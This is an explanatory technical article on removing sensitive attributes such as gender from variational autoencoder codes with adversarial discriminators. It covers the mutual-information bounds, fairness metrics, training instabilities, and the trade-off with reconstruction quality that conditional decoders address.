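# Removing sensitive attributes from VAE representations with adversarial discriminators: fairness against reconstruction

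## What a VAE stores and what it means to remove an attribute from it

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that compress data and then rebuild it. The encoder turns a photograph of a face, for example, into a short vector of numbers, the latent code z, and the decoder turns z back into a photograph. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the design in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). People use VAEs to generate new images, and they also use the codes on their own. Since z is far shorter than the photograph and keeps much of its content, a classifier can take z as its input instead of the pixels.

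A classifier that works from a VAE's code, z, may rely on information it should not use. Gender and age shape a face, so they end up in its code. A labelled property of this kind is called a sensitive attribute (a). Removing a from z means training the encoder so that z does not help predict a. The usual tool is a discriminator, a network that trains alongside the encoder to predict a from z while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. Removal may make the rebuilt faces worse and classifiers that work from z less accurate. Much of the research measures how much reconstruction quality or accuracy is lost for a given gain in fairness.

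### From a face to a code and back

A VAE is a probability model of images, as Kingma and Welling (2019) explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*. The model assumes that a code z is drawn from a fixed prior distribution p(z), and that the decoder then turns z into a distribution over images, p(x|z). The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, so the coordinates of z are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fitting this model directly would require computing p(x), the probability it gives to a real photograph x. This is an integral over every possible z, which has no exact solution and no efficient estimate. To get around this, the encoder takes x and outputs q(z|x), an approximation to the distribution of codes that could have produced x.

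Take one colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 12,288 numbers. The encoder maps them to two lists, each perhaps 100 numbers long: the means μ and the standard deviations σ of a Gaussian. So a face corresponds to a small cloud of codes, and the VAE has to pick one point from the cloud before the decoder can run. It does this by drawing random noise ε from a standard Gaussian and setting

z = μ + σ × ε

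Training uses gradients, which give the direction in which to change each weight, and no gradient passes through a direct random draw of z. Drawing ε at random and computing z from it makes z an ordinary function of μ and σ, so the gradient can reach the encoder. Kingma and Welling call this the reparameterisation trick.

Training then raises a single quantity for each photograph, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, write it with two terms:

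ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

E[log p(x|z)] is the reconstruction term. For the photograph above, we draw z from the cloud, run the decoder, and compute the log probability that its output gives to the 12,288 true pixel values. E is the average over such draws. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian of fixed width for every pixel value, this term is a constant minus a multiple of the average squared error between the original face and the rebuilt one.

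The KL term charges the encoder for moving the cloud away from the prior. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. With Gaussians it has a simple form, and each coordinate of z contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL term, and it carries no information about the face because it has the same distribution for every photograph. Any coordinate that distinguishes one face from another increases the KL term.

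The ELBO is called a bound because it can never exceed log p(x), the log probability of the photograph under the model. Log p(x) equals the ELBO plus the KL divergence between the encoder's approximation q(z|x) and the true distribution of codes given x, and that divergence is never negative. Raising the ELBO therefore makes the photograph more probable under the model, brings the encoder's approximation closer to the true distribution, or does both.

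### Why gender ends up in the code

A VAE stores gender even though gender appears nowhere in the ELBO. Suppose the encoder devotes one coordinate to gender, with μ = +1 for women's faces, μ = −1 for men's, and σ = 0.5 for both. The coordinate adds ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or 0.82 nats, to the KL term for each photograph. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) It also helps the decoder predict hair, jaw, beard and make-up. Spread over 12,288 pixel values, 0.82 nats comes to less than 0.0001 nats per value. If the coordinate raises the decoder's log-likelihood by more than that per value on average, storing gender raises the ELBO, and training pushes the encoder towards storing it.

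The same trade-off determines what a VAE leaves out. Encoding an attribute that changes only a few pixels, such as a small earring, may never reduce the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the KL term. Gender and age change many more pixels, so encoding them is more likely to lower the total loss.

In a real encoder, unlike in the example, gender information can be spread across dozens of coordinates and mixed with pose and lighting, because the ELBO does not require gender to have its own coordinate. So one cannot simply find the right number in z and delete it. Some researchers, including Creager and colleagues, try to train codes that keep attributes in separate coordinates, but this requires additions to the standard VAE.

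To say how much of a is in z, researchers use mutual information:

I(a;z) = E[log ( p(a,z) / (p(a) p(z)) )]

The average runs over pairs of attribute and code. I(a;z) is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about a. If a and z are independent, p(a,z) equals p(a)p(z) everywhere, making the logarithm and I(a;z) zero. With equal numbers of men and women, the uncertainty about gender is exactly 1 bit. In the invented coordinate above, the sign gives the right gender about 97.7% of the time, so the coordinate contains at least 0.84 of that bit.

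A heavier KL penalty, as in the variant known as β-VAE, limits what the code z carries about gender only by limiting what it carries about the whole photograph. The code depends on gender only through the pixels, so I(a;z) cannot exceed I(x;z), the information that z carries about the photograph. A decomposition that Creager and colleagues reproduce implies that the KL term, averaged over all photographs, is never smaller than I(x;z). If the penalty is heavy enough, the encoder outputs the same distribution for every face. I(a;z) is then zero, but the decoder returns much the same blurred average for every photograph. Removing an attribute usefully means lowering I(a;z) while keeping as much of the rest of I(x;z) as possible.

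### Why deleting the label does not help

Deleting the gender column from a dataset of face images does not change what a VAE stores, because the column was never an input. The encoder computes z from the pixels, which still contain the same information about gender.

Deleting the sensitive column from a table of personal records changes the input. But the remaining columns, such as occupation or neighbourhood, often correlate with the deleted one, and an encoder that compresses them well will keep that correlation. Papers in this field commonly call x the "non-sensitive" data, which is misleading because the term means only that x does not contain the label.

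Deleting the labels for *a* also does some harm, because training *a* out of a representation requires them, and so does checking whether a classifier treats two groups alike. A reasonable requirement is that the labels not be used after training. The method that Creager and colleagues propose needs *a* only while the encoder trains, which is convenient because legal limits often make such data hard to collect.

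### The promise of a fair code

The idea of building fairness into the code goes back to Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013). *Learning Fair Representations* set up an optimisation problem with two competing goals, to encode the data as well as possible and to hide any information about membership in the protected group. It aimed for both group fairness, meaning that the share of a protected group with a positive classification equals the share in the whole population, and individual fairness, meaning that similar people receive similar treatment. The paper did not use a VAE, but the same two goals apply to one, with maximising the ELBO as the first goal.

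Removing a sensitive attribute from the code is attractive because one party can train the encoder carefully, once, and after that nobody has to trust the vendors who use the code. Slides on the paper, hosted online by ICML, the machine learning conference where it appeared, describe a vendor who receives the code and builds a predictor from it. They list reuse in additional classification tasks as part of the key idea. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, similarly worry that third parties will use the code for objectives its maker does not know.

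If z is independent of a, any classifier that takes only z predicts positives at the same rate in both groups. To prove this, let g(z) be the probability that the classifier makes a positive prediction. The share of positives in each group is the average of g(z) over that group's codes. Because z is independent of a, the codes of groups 0 and 1 have the same distribution, so the two averages are equal. This holds whatever the classifier predicts and whether or not its designer cares about fairness.

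The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the classifier must take only z as input, so the guarantee no longer applies if a vendor adds a postcode or the original photograph. Second, z must be exactly independent of a, because even a small I(a;z) can allow a substantial gap between groups. Suppose z is a single binary digit that equals 1 for 57% of group 1 and 43% of group 0, and the groups are equal in size. The mutual information is only about 0.014 bits out of a possible 1, yet a classifier that outputs yes whenever the digit is 1 produces a gap of 14 percentage points between the groups.

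### Three ways to count the difference

Let y be the true answer to some later question and ŷ the classifier's prediction, both either 0 or 1. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of positive predictions:

| P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) |

Demographic parity, which does not use y, holds when the gap is zero. Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate, the share of people with y = 1 whom the classifier marks positive, to be the same in both groups. Equalized odds requires this and also equal false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of people with y = 0 whom the classifier marks positive.

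In an invented example, a program accepts or rejects photographs for identity cards. A usable photograph has y = 1, and an accepted one has ŷ = 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Usable photographs | 60 | 40 |
| Usable and accepted | 54 | 30 |
| Unusable photographs | 40 | 60 |
| Unusable but accepted | 4 | 12 |
| All accepted | 58 | 42 |

The program accepts 58% of group 0 and 42% of group 1, so the demographic parity gap is 16 points. The true positive rates are 54/60 = 90% and 30/40 = 75%, an equal opportunity gap of 15 points. The false positive rates are 4/40 = 10% and 12/60 = 20%. The program therefore violates equalized odds by 15 points on true positives and 10 points on false positives. Papers often report only the larger of these two gaps or their average, so the reader has to check which.

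The groups in the table differ in how many usable photographs they have, but this need not reflect anything about the people. *FRTE Demographics*, a page about face recognition tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists under-exposure of dark-skinned people as one way that poor photography produces differences between groups.

Whatever its cause, the difference puts the fairness measures in conflict. A program that made no mistakes would accept 60 people from group 0 and 40 from group 1, which satisfies equalized odds but leaves a demographic parity gap of 20 points. A classifier that works from a code independent of a must accept equal shares of both groups, so it cannot match this program and loses accuracy. Suppose instead that the program accepts 50 from each group, choosing usable photographs first. The demographic parity gap is now zero, but the program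 rejects 10 usable photographs from group 0 and accepts 10 unusable ones from group 1. The true positive rates are then 83% and 100%, and the false positive rates are 0% and 17%. Independence of z and a guarantees demographic parity but not the other two. Madras and colleagues therefore connect each fairness measure to its own objective for the discriminator.

These gaps occur in practice in face recognition. *Face Recognition*, a talk by Grother (2026) on NIST's tests, showed an algorithm that, at one fixed threshold, wrongly matched two different men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland and about once in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. A false match is a false positive, so the algorithm violates equalized odds, with false positive rates that differ by a factor of about fifteen.

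## How the discriminator pushes the attribute out of the latent code

Most later work on censoring starts from the method in Edwards and Storkey's *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015). They credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with introducing the underlying idea in 1991, which is to learn a representation by making something hard to predict from it. Besides an encoder, decoder and discriminator, their model has a predictor that estimates a target y from z. The encoder doesn't use the random noise of a VAE, which makes the mechanism easier to follow.

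### One loss, two opposing updates

A single loss covers all four networks:

L = αC + βD + γE

C is the reconstruction cost, the average squared difference between x and its rebuilt version. E is the predictor's error on y. D records how well the discriminator predicts a. If h(z) is the probability that the discriminator gives to a = 1, then D is the average over the data of

a log h(z) + (1 − a) log(1 − h(z))

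D is 0 when the discriminator is always right and certain, and −ln 2 (about −0.693) when it outputs one half for every code. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between the terms of the objective. γ can be zero if there is no prediction task in mind, and α can be zero if the code will never be reused for another task.

Training updates the discriminator's parameters φ to raise L and all other parameters θ to lower it. Only D depends on φ, so the discriminator raises L by predicting the attribute a more accurately. The encoder affects all three terms, and it must produce codes that the decoder and the predictor can use but the discriminator cannot.

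In principle one would train the discriminator to its optimum before every change to the encoder. That is far too slow, so Edwards and Storkey alternate single steps. Their printed algorithm crosses the two parameter sets (the line for the adversary's update overwrites θ, and the line for the autoencoder's update overwrites φ), and it uses α both for the step size and for the reconstruction weight. With those slips corrected and η as the step size, it reads:

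```
repeat
    take a random batch of x, y, a
    z = encoder(x)
    compute C from decoder(z), E from predictor(z), D from discriminator(z)
    L = αC + βD + γE
    if it is the discriminator's turn:
        φ ← φ + η × (gradient of L with respect to φ)
    otherwise:
        θ ← θ − η × (gradient of L with respect to θ)
    switch turns
until out of time
```

They offer no proof that this converges, only that a solution of the minimax problem is a fixed point of the procedure.

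Many implementations combine the two updates by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer passes codes forward unchanged and multiplies the returning gradients by a negative number. A single backward pass then trains the discriminator to predict the attribute and the encoder to make that prediction harder. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, describes this as the standard framework.

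### Removing text from faces

Edwards and Storkey tested the method on images as well as on tables of personal data. They converted 10,168 photographs of faces to greyscale, shrank them to 100 by 80 pixels, and printed surnames at random places on half of the training images. The attribute a was whether an image contained text. During training, the model never saw the same photograph both with and without text, only two separate sets of images labelled by whether they contained text.

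The discriminator in this experiment took the rebuilt image as input instead of the latent code, because the aim was a clean picture and not a reusable representation. There was no predictor, and the weights were α = 1 and β = 10. The autoencoder worked on patches of 5 by 5 pixels. A small classifier first estimated whether each patch contained text. If it found none, the model copied the patch unchanged; otherwise, the autoencoder redrew it. Edwards and Storkey used 200 photographs, each with and without text, to choose these settings, and kept 49 more for the test.

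The model filled in plausible skin and background where the text had been, though zooming in revealed artefacts. Edwards and Storkey show sample images but report no error figure. Text is also easy to remove, since it covers a few patches and the model can copy the rest. Gender affects most of a face, and they left its removal to future work.

### The objective for a VAE

Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, put the discriminator on the code of a VAE. Write q(a|z) for the probability that the discriminator gives to the true value of a. Training then works on the average over photographs of

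ELBO(x) − λ log q(a|z)

The encoder and decoder maximise this objective, and the discriminator minimises it. The censoring weight λ has the same role as β. Suppose the discriminator gives probability 0.9 to the correct gender for a photograph. Then −log q is 0.105, and with λ = 10 the second term adds 1.05. If the encoder changes the code so that the probability drops to 0.5, the term adds 6.93. The change raises the objective as long as it lowers the ELBO by less than 5.88 nats.

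Wang and colleagues arrive at this objective from mutual information. What they would like to subtract from the ELBO is λ I(a;z), but I(a;z) depends on p(a|z), the true distribution of the attribute given a code, which nobody knows. The discriminator stands in for it. By definition,

I(a;z) = H(a) + E[log p(a|z)]

where H(a) is the uncertainty about a before anyone sees z, 0.693 nats for two equal groups. Replacing p with the discriminator's q leaves a remainder:

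I(a;z) = H(a) + E[log q(a|z)] + E[KL(p(a|z) ‖ q(a|z))]

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term gives a lower bound:

I(a;z) ≥ H(a) + E[log q(a|z)]

The lower bound on the mutual information between a and z is H(a) + E[log q(a|z)]. H(a) depends only on the data, so the networks can change the bound only through E[log q(a|z)]. The discriminator raises this term, which moves the bound up towards the true mutual information, while the encoder pushes the bound down by lowering the same term.

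The bound equals I(a;z) only if q(a|z) = p(a|z) for every code. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, prove that this q(a|z) is also the optimal discriminator for a fixed encoder. Setting the derivative of the log-loss to zero at each z, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives p(a,z)/p(z), which is p(a|z).

When the discriminator is not optimal, the encoder minimises a bound that is lower than I(a;z). Suppose z has a coordinate equal to +1 for women and −1 for men, and the discriminator is so badly trained that it outputs one half for every code. The bound is then 0.693 − 0.693 = 0, although I(a;z) is at its maximum of 0.693 nats. The encoder also receives no gradient from the discriminator, because the output does not vary with z. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove the same point in *PASS* for methods that alter the data.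 They also found that a new classifier, trained after the model was finished, recovered much more about the attribute than the original discriminator had.

A common response is to make the discriminator large. A large network can represent p(a|z), but a few alternating gradient steps may not find it while the encoder keeps changing. *Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release* (2026), which derives the same bound, therefore goes too far in concluding that the attribute is guaranteed to be absent if an expressive enough adversary fails to extract it.

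λ must also be large enough to outweigh the loss in reconstruction. Suppose a face image has 12,288 pixel values, and knowing gender improves the decoder's log-likelihood by 0.01 nats per value, or about 123 nats in all. Against an optimal discriminator, removing gender completely improves the encoder's objective by λ × 0.693. If the decoder can learn gender only from z, removal therefore gives a net improvement only when λ exceeds roughly 177. Wang and colleagues avoid much of this conflict by giving the decoder the attribute a as an extra input. In their experiments on the MNIST handwritten digits, the discriminator's accuracy at identifying the digit fell towards chance as λ rose.

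### From the discriminator to a parity gap

Mutual information is not what a person at the receiving end of a classifier experiences. Edwards and Storkey link the discriminator to the demographic parity gap through the H-divergence, a measure of how well a given family of classifiers can tell two distributions apart. Let H be a family of functions η that map a code to 0 or 1, and let Z₀ and Z₁ be the codes of the two groups. Then

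d_H(Z₀, Z₁) = 2 × the largest value, over η in H, of | P(η(Z₀) = 1) − P(η(Z₁) = 1) |

For any classifier in H that takes only z as input,

demographic parity gap ≤ ½ d_H(Z₀, Z₁)

The bound holds because the maximum is taken over a set of values that includes the classifier's gap. Madras and colleagues prove a version for all binary functions. Given a classifier, they build a discriminator that outputs the opposite of the classifier's prediction. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, this discriminator's score equals the classifier's gap. The best discriminator scores at least as high, so its score is an upper bound on the gap of every classifier.

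The guarantee therefore covers only classifiers in the discriminator's family, and it depends on the discriminator being the best of them. A vendor who uses a larger network may find a larger gap. The discriminator is also trained on only a sample of the data, so the guarantee must allow for sampling error. Edwards and Storkey quote a result in which this allowance grows with the complexity of the family and shrinks with the number of examples.

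When the two groups are equal in size, the best possible accuracy at predicting a equals ½(1 + Δ), where Δ is the largest parity gap that any classifier can have. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to measure fairness by converting accuracy directly into a gap. The resulting gap looks worse than the discriminator's loss suggests.

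If a discriminator is right 60% of the time and always assigns probability 0.6 to its guess, its average log q(a|z) is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.673. The bound on mutual information is then 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.020 nats, about 3% of the maximum. If the discriminator is equally accurate on both groups, a classifier that accepts everyone the discriminator labels as group 1 accepts 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, a gap of 0.20.

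| Discriminator's accuracy | Lower bound on I(a;z), in nats | Parity gap if used as a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.131 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.80 |

Near chance, the information the code carries about the attribute is about half the square of the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. Cutting the gap by a factor of ten, from 0.20 to 0.02, requires cutting the information by a factor of a hundred. A classifier built on the codes can still favour one group by 20 points when the discriminator's loss is 0.673, which is easy to mistake for success because the chance level is 0.693.

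Loss curves also need careful interpretation. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that the discriminator's loss fell sharply without the adversarial penalty, but rose and then levelled off with it. The paper takes the second curve as a sign that the encoder suppressed the attribute, but the same curve would appear if the discriminator had stopped keeping up with the encoder.

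*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) tests a representation against an optimal adversary, defined as the downstream classifier with the largest parity gap. It shows that for binary predictions this gap corresponds to the covariance between prediction and attribute. (With equal groups, the covariance is a quarter of the gap.) An ordinary classifier trained to predict the attribute is therefore a good enough approximation to the optimal adversary.

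### A discriminator that is too strong or too weak

Edwards and Storkey identified the main practical difficulty early. The encoder receives weak gradients if the discriminator is too competent, and uninformative gradients if the discriminator is not competent enough.

A discriminator usually computes a score and converts it to a probability q for the true attribute. The gradient of log q with respect to that score is 1 − q, so the encoder receives a signal of 0.01 when q is 0.99 and 0.9 when q is 0.1. It therefore makes its smallest changes to the faces whose gender the discriminator identifies most confidently and its largest changes to those the discriminator already gets wrong. Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, calls this signal paradoxical and blames it for the method's instability.

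Edwards and Storkey tried skipping discriminator updates when the discriminator's accuracy was above 90%, and encoder updates when it was below 60%. This sometimes helped, and they called for more investigation. A drawback of the lower threshold is that the encoder pauses at a gap of 0.20, which corresponds to 60% accuracy with equal groups (see the table above), and resumes only if the discriminator improves.

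Knobbout replaces the thresholds with a sliding scale called dampening:

d = max(0, accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

Here g is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label in the batch. If 60% of a batch are women and the discriminator is right 80% of the time, d is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Both networks update at every step. When d is near 0, the encoder trains mostly like a normal autoencoder, which gives the discriminator time to learn. When d is near 1, the discriminator hardly changes and the encoder trains on the discriminator's full signal.

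Knobbout combines this with stacking, an idea he takes from earlier work by Kenfack and colleagues. Stacking means freezing the encoder after a first round of training and training a second encoder on its output, then perhaps a third. Each new encoder receives only the previous one's output, so it cannot recover information about a that an earlier round destroyed.

Stacking encoders also avoids the need to choose the weight λ (or β). Knobbout objects that nobody knows in advance how the weight will affect the result, that no value guarantees any level of censoring, and that nobody can explain the choice to the people it affects. He prefers to set a limit, for example that a competent adversary must not exceed 60% accuracy, and add encoders until the codes meet it or time runs out.

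If the discriminator's weight β is very low, the encoder censors nothing. If it is very high, the encoder can output the same code for every input, which defeats any discriminator but makes the code useless. Edwards and Storkey call this the trivial solution and rely on the other terms of the loss to prevent it. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income and the sensitive attribute is gender, they found that raising β relative to γ lowered the parity gap roughly linearly up to a point, after which raising it further had little effect.

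Knobbout tested his method on 25,000 film reviews, using a standard text encoder to turn each review into 512 numbers. The attribute to remove was whether the review was positive. After censoring, he trained two new classifiers to recover this attribute, for which chance accuracy was 50%. The figures are means and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Censoring method | Logistic regression recovers | Neural network recovers |
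|---|---|---|
| None | 79% ± 1 | 81% ± 0 |
| Alternating, neural network as discriminator | 68% ± 12 | 69% ± 12 |
| Alternating, logistic regression as discriminator | 62% ± 14 | 65% ± 13 |
| Dampening, one encoder | 58% ± 3 | 61% ± 4 |
| Dampening, three stacked encoders | 53% ± 3 | 53% ± 3 |

Two runs of the alternating method could easily differ by 15 points. The simpler discriminator did no worse than the more powerful one, although Madras and colleagues advise making the discriminator as strong as possible. Knobbout's explanation is that logistic regression converges faster and so gives the encoder a more useful signal at each turn.

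Dampening alone does not always remove more of the attribute than alternating updates. In a second experiment, the attribute was whether a handwritten digit was an 8, so always guessing "no" was right 90% of the time. A neural network recovered the attribute with 98% accuracy after dampening with one encoder, compared with 95% after alternating updates. Its accuracy fell to 93% only when dampening used three encoders, and each extra encoder made the reconstructions worse. These were plain autoencoders, so the figures do not carry over directly to VAEs, where the noise and the KL term already limit what the code holds.

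### An encoder that overshoots

Another flaw of the likelihood objective is that it rewards the encoder for making the discriminator wrong, even though consistently wrong predictions of a binary attribute are as informative as correct ones. Suppose a coordinate of z is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the discriminator has learned this. If the encoder flips the sign, the discriminator's accuracy drops from 100% to 0%, but I(a;z) stays at its maximum. The discriminator then learns the new sign, and the encoder can flip it again.

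Roy and Boddeti change the encoder's goal. The discriminator still trains to predict a, but the encoder now minimises

KL(q(a|z) ‖ uniform) = log m − entropy of q(a|z)

where m is the number of values that a can take. The encoder does best when the discriminator gives every value the same probability. With two groups, this means that the encoder stops at one half, whereas the likelihood objective keeps pushing q towards zero.

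They illustrate the difference with an attribute that has three values, the first being correct. The discriminator outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) give the correct value the same probability, so the likelihood objective scores them equally. But the first output still makes some values more likely than others, while the second reveals nothing about the attribute and has the higher entropy, about 1.10 nats against 1.01. With the entropy objective, the encoder's update needs no labels, so the encoder can also learn from photographs whose gender nobody has recorded, though the discriminator still needs some labelled ones.

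If the discriminator were optimal, the average of log p(a|z) over the true labels would equal minus the average entropy of p(a|z), so the averages of the two objectives would differ only by the constant log m, which has no effect on training. Any benefit of one objective over the other must therefore come from the period when the discriminator is not optimal, which in practice is nearly all of training.

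To study this period, Roy and Boddeti reduced every network to a single weight and gave the model four copies of one input, each with a different combination of two binary labels. There is nothing to learn from such data, and the correct weights are all zero. With the predictor's weight held at zero, the likelihood version circled this point without reaching it, while the entropy version converged. With a discriminator that squares its input, both versions converged. The example shows that cycling can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens in large networks.

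One test used photographs of the faces of 38 people, lit from five directions. The aim was to remove the lighting direction while keeping the identity. Both objectives gave 89% accuracy on identity. An adversary recovered the lighting direction 57% of the time with the likelihood objective and 40% with the entropy objective, where chance is 20%. It is unclear how much of this gain would appear if the test were repeated. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) lists 57% for the entropy method on the same dataset, in a table that draws on earlier publications.

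Klein and Nabi propose focal entropy for attributes with many values, such as a person's identity. A target of equal probabilities across thousands of people puts little weight on the few who look alike, who are the hardest to make indistinguishable in the latent code. Focal entropy gives half of the target probability to the most similar values and half to all the rest. On CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, a classifier identified the person 6.1% of the time after ordinary entropy training and less than 1% after focal entropy training. Accuracy on the facial attributes was 90% in both cases. Focal entropy offers little benefit for a two-valued attribute such as gender, which has no such group of similar values.

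### Stability since 2025

Researchers still use adversarial censoring, but they also report problems with it. *TabChange* (2026), a method for changing one attribute in a row of a table, uses a discriminator when that attribute is strongly related to the others, and then gives the decoder the new value. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* warns that adversarial training can be unstable, is sensitive to the discriminator's capacity, and often removes the attribute only partly.

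Much of the recent work controls how fast the encoder and discriminator learn relative to each other. Klein and Nabi identify unequal learning speeds as the problem and add the discriminator only once the encoder produces useful codes. *Adversarial Fair Multi-View Clustering* (2025) adjusts the strength of the gradient reversal during training along an S-shaped curve. For graphs of connected people or items, *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) limits how sharply the model's output can change when its input changes. Sinigaglia and colleagues replace the discriminator with a penalty on the distance between each group's codes and the same standard Gaussian.

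An older line of work keeps the adversary but avoids training it in alternation with the encoder. In *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019) found an exact solution for the case where every network is linear, and extended it to non-linear functions with kernels, which amount to linear models on fixed non-linear features. Their trade-off was comparable to that of deep networks trained in alternation. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) keeps a deep encoder but replaces the discriminator with kernel ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and can be solved exactly at each step. The encoder therefore always trains against the best adversary in that family. The family is limited, though, and a vendor who trains a deep network on the codes may be using a function outside it.

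## What removal costs in reconstruction, and what giving the decoder the attribute recovers

The decoder reconstructs the face from z, while the discriminator pushes the encoder to remove information from z. The unavoidable increase in reconstruction error from removing gender is almost zero when measured in nats, but it can be large in squared error, which most image decoders train on. A conditional decoder, which also receives the attribute a as input, can undo most of that increase.

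### How much information the code has to give up

The encoder computes z from x and some random noise, so a gender label tells someone who already has the photograph nothing more about z. In symbols, I(a;z|x) = 0. The information that x and a together give about z splits in two ways:

I(x,a;z) = I(x;z) + I(a;z|x)

I(x,a;z) = I(a;z) + I(x;z|a)

Since I(a;z|x) is zero, it follows that

I(x;z) = I(a;z) + I(x;z|a)

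Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, start from this identity. If z is independent of a, the term I(a;z) disappears, and

I(x;z) = I(x;z|a) = H(x|a) − H(x|z,a) ≤ H(x|a)

H(x|a) is the uncertainty about the photograph that remains once the gender is known. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves the same bound and shows that the code reaches it when the code and the gender together identify the photograph (H(x|z,a) = 0).

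With two groups of equal size, knowing a reduces the uncertainty about x by at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. So a code that reaches the bound narrows the photograph down to two candidates, one from each group. An ideal decoder gives each candidate a probability of one half and loses 0.693 nats, or about 0.00006 nats for each of the photograph's 12,288 pixel values. Removing gender incompletely recovers little of this loss, because leaving ε nats about gender in the code raises the bound by only ε.

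An encoder without randomness can reach the bound only if the photographs of the two groups pair up with equal probabilities. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* concludes that the bound is out of reach otherwise, but a randomised encoder, such as a VAE's, can still reach it if the code has enough possible values. In this invented example, each entry is the probability, within the group, of a photograph occurring together with a code:

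| Photograph | Group | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In both groups the three codes have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the code gives no information about the group. But each code corresponds to exactly one photograph in each group, so the code and group together identify the photograph. Gradient training may not find such an encoder for real faces.

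### Why the rebuilt faces blur anyway

A decoder trained on squared error has to output one value for each pixel. Suppose a pixel on the cheek is 0.7 in the woman's photograph and 0.3 in the man's, and z does not show which is right. The decoder minimizes its expected error by outputting the average, 0.5, a grey that matches neither photograph. This is off by 0.2 either way, for a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. Always guessing 0.7 would be exactly right half the time and off by 0.4 the other half, for an average squared error of 0.08.

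The loss in log-likelihood depends on the standard deviation of the decoder's Gaussian. If it is 0.1, an extra squared error of 0.04 on one pixel value lowers the log-likelihood by 0.04 / (2 × 0.01) = 2 nats, almost three times what the ideal decoder loses on the whole photograph.

With gender removed from z, an ideal decoder would be uncertain only about which of two complete photographs is right, the woman's or the man's. The usual decoder treats pixels as independent given z, so it cannot represent that the woman's cheek must appear with the woman's hair. Its reconstruction loss counts the same uncertainty again at every pixel where the two photographs differ. Hair, beard and make-up therefore blur, while a background that does not depend on gender can stay sharp.

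### Telling the decoder the answer

A conditional decoder models p(x|z,a) instead of p(x|z). Given the label a, it can output 0.7 for the woman and 0.3 for the man, which removes the extra error of 0.04.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, show that giving the decoder the attribute a is also the right way to train a code z that should lose only a. When z is independent of a, I(x;z) = H(x|a) − H(x|z,a), and H(x|a) depends only on the data. Keeping as much information about x as possible is therefore the same as making x as predictable as possible from z and a together. If the decoder doesn't receive a, the reconstruction loss encourages the encoder to store the attribute that the discriminator is trained to remove.

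The tests used vectors that language models compute from text, and a penalty on dependence instead of a discriminator. On short biographies, newly trained classifiers recovered gender about 56% of the time, roughly chance, and still predicted profession with about 74% accuracy. A competing method that also had no profession labels reached about 56% profession accuracy at the same level of removal. The two methods differ in more than the decoder, so reconstruction may not explain the whole gap.

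The theory behind their method assumes that everything else in the data is independent of a, which is rarely true of faces, where beards, for example, depend on gender. Simai and colleagues simulated this with three hidden numbers and a four-valued attribute that depended on the first number to an adjustable degree. At every degree of dependence, a new classifier predicted the attribute with accuracy near chance, 25%. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable from z, while the first became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew. For beards, z could then record whether someone has more or less beard than is usual for their gender, and the decoder would need the gender label to reconstruct the beard.

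A conditional decoder also changes which codes maximize the ELBO. In the invented example at the start, the gender coordinate added 0.82 nats to the KL term but improved reconstruction enough to offset them. Once the decoder has the label, the coordinate still adds 0.82 nats but no longer improves reconstruction, so training should drop it. Moyer and colleagues make the general point that compression combined with a conditional decoder pushes the attribute out of the code.

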